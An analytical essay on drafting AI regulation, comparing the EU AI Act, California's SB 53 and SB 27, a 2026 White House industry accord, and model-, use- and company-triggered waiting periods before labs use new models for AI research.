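The EU AI Act prohibits certain "AI practices" without naming who must comply, but its list of practices identifies them by what they do: putting a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. A general chatbot on a school computer is probably lawful under the ban on inferring emotions, but a teacher who asked it to read a pupil's mood might break the ban. The maximum fine for breaking these bans is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses and to add another prohibited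 practice, involving systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold itself. These powers partly address the o1-mini problem, but they require officials who can recognise a dangerous small model.

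A firm in a European regulatory sandbox agrees on a plan with a national authority. If the firm follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority won't fine it for breaking the EU AI Act, but the firm remains liable for damage to others. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it would be a poor basis for halting research.

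SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is closer to the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If it and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from using its models internally. The law requires disclosure and does not forbid any research. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

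The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, uses only the company as its trigger. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

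On 3 December the administration and six companies set deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord", a phrase from Semafor quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

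The accord isn't a command in von Wright's terms, because no threat of punishment backs it. It also doesn't cover companies that did not sign, so a new laboratory could train the world's strongest model next year without having promised anything.

### Testing models like aircraft

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed binding rules modelled on the American aviation regulator. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release only if the results showed an unacceptable risk of one of these four kinds, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

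The model triggers the testing, but the aviation regulator does more than test aircraft. It approves an aircraft's design, and separately certifies the airline and the pilot who fly it. Its rules also depend on the use, so an airline carrying passengers has to meet stricter standards than someone who flies for pleasure. The comparison therefore supports combining triggers more strongly than it supports relying on tests of models.

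Aircraft are also easier to approve than AI models. An aircraft design stays much the same until the manufacturer asks to change it, while a developer can alter a model every week. Engineers have a good idea of how much load will break a wing, but nobody has an equally reliable test for loss of control of an AI. Amodei's November outline would extend the government's blocking power to training and internal use. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks the science of risk assessment is still too weak to avoid contested judgement calls.

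The June version blocks only deployment, so a company could use a model that had failed its tests to design the next one. The waiting period Amodei later proposed is meant to slow this kind of use.

### A waiting period drafted three ways

Suppose a legislature wants a 60-day wait before anyone uses a new model for AI research, meaning work to make general-purpose models more capable. Testing a model for safety does not count as AI research here. The rule could be triggered by a model, a use or a company.

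| Trigger | Draft |
|---|---|
| Model | If a model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, nobody may use it for AI research until 60 days after its developer registers the finished weights with an auditor. |
| Use | Anyone who uses a model for AI research must use one that its developer finished at least 60 days earlier. |
| Company | A company that, with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 12 months may not use a model for its own AI research until 60 days after it last changed the model's weights. |

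If a large laboratory finishes and registers a model on 1 March, all three drafts let its researchers start using the model on 30 April. The drafts differ in what happens outside that laboratory and in how anyone would prove a breach.

If a rule is triggered by a model, the developer has to register the weights, and then everyone with access to the model has to wait, including customers. The developer can prove the date with a hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any of them change. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests filing the hash with an auditor. If the developer's records show that it used weights with that hash for research before the wait ended, it has broken the rule. A customer's breach is much harder to prove, because it depends on what the customer asked the model to do.

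A developer could evade this draft by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations or by using a team of smaller models. annawang's version would instead cover a family of models once any of them is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Under this comparison, small improvements add up. For example, if "substantially" means five points on some test and a developer improves its model by two points at a time, the third improvement puts it six points above the last model that waited, so the wait applies. A developer would face a penalty for wrongly claiming that a model was not covered.

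A rule triggered by a model burdens large developers and outside researchers who want the newest model, such as a university group that studies training methods. People who work only with small models lose nothing.

**By use.** This draft binds anybody who does AI research, from OpenAI's engineers to a student improving a language model for a dissertation. Most of them can check a model's release date and assume that its developer finished it before then. It is harder to know what they use the model for. Inside a large company, auditors could check the kind of records that *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes, which list the chip time, purpose, user and model for every computing job. Dean and Larsen think their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

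No such records exist for the public, so a company that sells access would have to examine its customers' requests. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is AI research, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would catch 950 and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 91 per cent of its flags would be false. Users could also disguise their work, or honestly request something that has other uses. For example, a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers speeds up both the training of AI models and weather forecasts.

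The burden therefore falls on a great many people who pose little danger, and part of it is a loss of privacy. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, suggests a simpler rule about use, under which laboratories could do internal research only with models they have released to the public. Release is easy to observe. But a company could release a model at an absurd price, and regulators would have to decide whether a model like Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to verified customers, counts as public.

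**By company.** This draft binds a handful of companies, which can be identified from their accounts. Evidence of a breach would come from records of computing jobs, auditors and employees who report violations. California may soon have a similar law. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ operations. Such a developer could not use a model to automate research for a set period after last changing its weights, but could still train it, evaluate it, sell access to it or run it for safety and security. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that these companies use for frontier research.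 Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

Starting the clock at the last change to the weights prevents a company from registering an early version and then improving it. A company that updates its model every week can still do research by setting aside a copy each week and using each copy once it is 60 days old. Its researchers would always work with a model about two months out of date.

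The easiest way to evade this draft is to have someone else do the research. A laboratory that spends $900 million a year could buy access to the new model on 1 March, use it for research at once and sell the results back to the company that built it. The draft needs a clause against buying such results, but even then the smaller laboratory could use the new model to improve its own. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes waits that apply only inside the developer from "uniform" waits that also apply outside it. A uniform wait would prevent this, but the developer would have to delay sales or monitor its customers, which brings back the problem with the draft triggered by use.

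The covered companies and their researchers bear most of the burden, while smaller competitors gain. Customers lose little as long as those companies can still sell their models.

A rule triggered by the company is probably the best of the three for slowing research at the largest laboratories, because it is the easiest to enforce without monitoring the public. But it still has to define AI research and specify when a model counts as new. These definitions would affect only the companies covered by the rule, but they would be no easier to write.

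### The order of the decisions

A drafter should decide what a rule is for before choosing its trigger. Crootof and Ard ask whether a speed limit written for human drivers should apply to a self-driving car. If the limit exists because people react slowly, perhaps it shouldn't, but if it exists to reduce pollution, it should. Whether a waiting period is suitable also depends on its aim. It fits well if the aim is to test a model before it helps to design its successor. If the aim is to slow progress as a whole, elifland and romeo think a cap on the computing power used for research would be about as good or slightly better.

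The drafter next identifies the point of change, which is what has to be different if the rule works. Here it is the model that a laboratory's researchers and automated systems use for the first 60 days. The drafter can then address the rule to whoever can make that change and answer for a failure, which in this case is the company.

It makes sense to choose a trigger only after deciding whom the rule should bind. The trigger should be a fact that identifies those people or companies and that officials can check without learning much else about anyone. Annual spending works fairly well for identifying large laboratories, but it would work badly for a rule against making biological weapons with AI, since the culprit might spend almost nothing.

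The drafter should consider who bears the burden last, because that depends on the other choices. The drafter should look for people the rule restricts without serving its aim, such as a safety team that can't study the new model or a university group that has to wait for it. An exemption may be enough to protect them, but if it isn't, the trigger is usually the easiest thing to change. Raising the threshold from $1 billion to $2 billion would free a medium-sized company from the wait without changing the rule for the largest ones.
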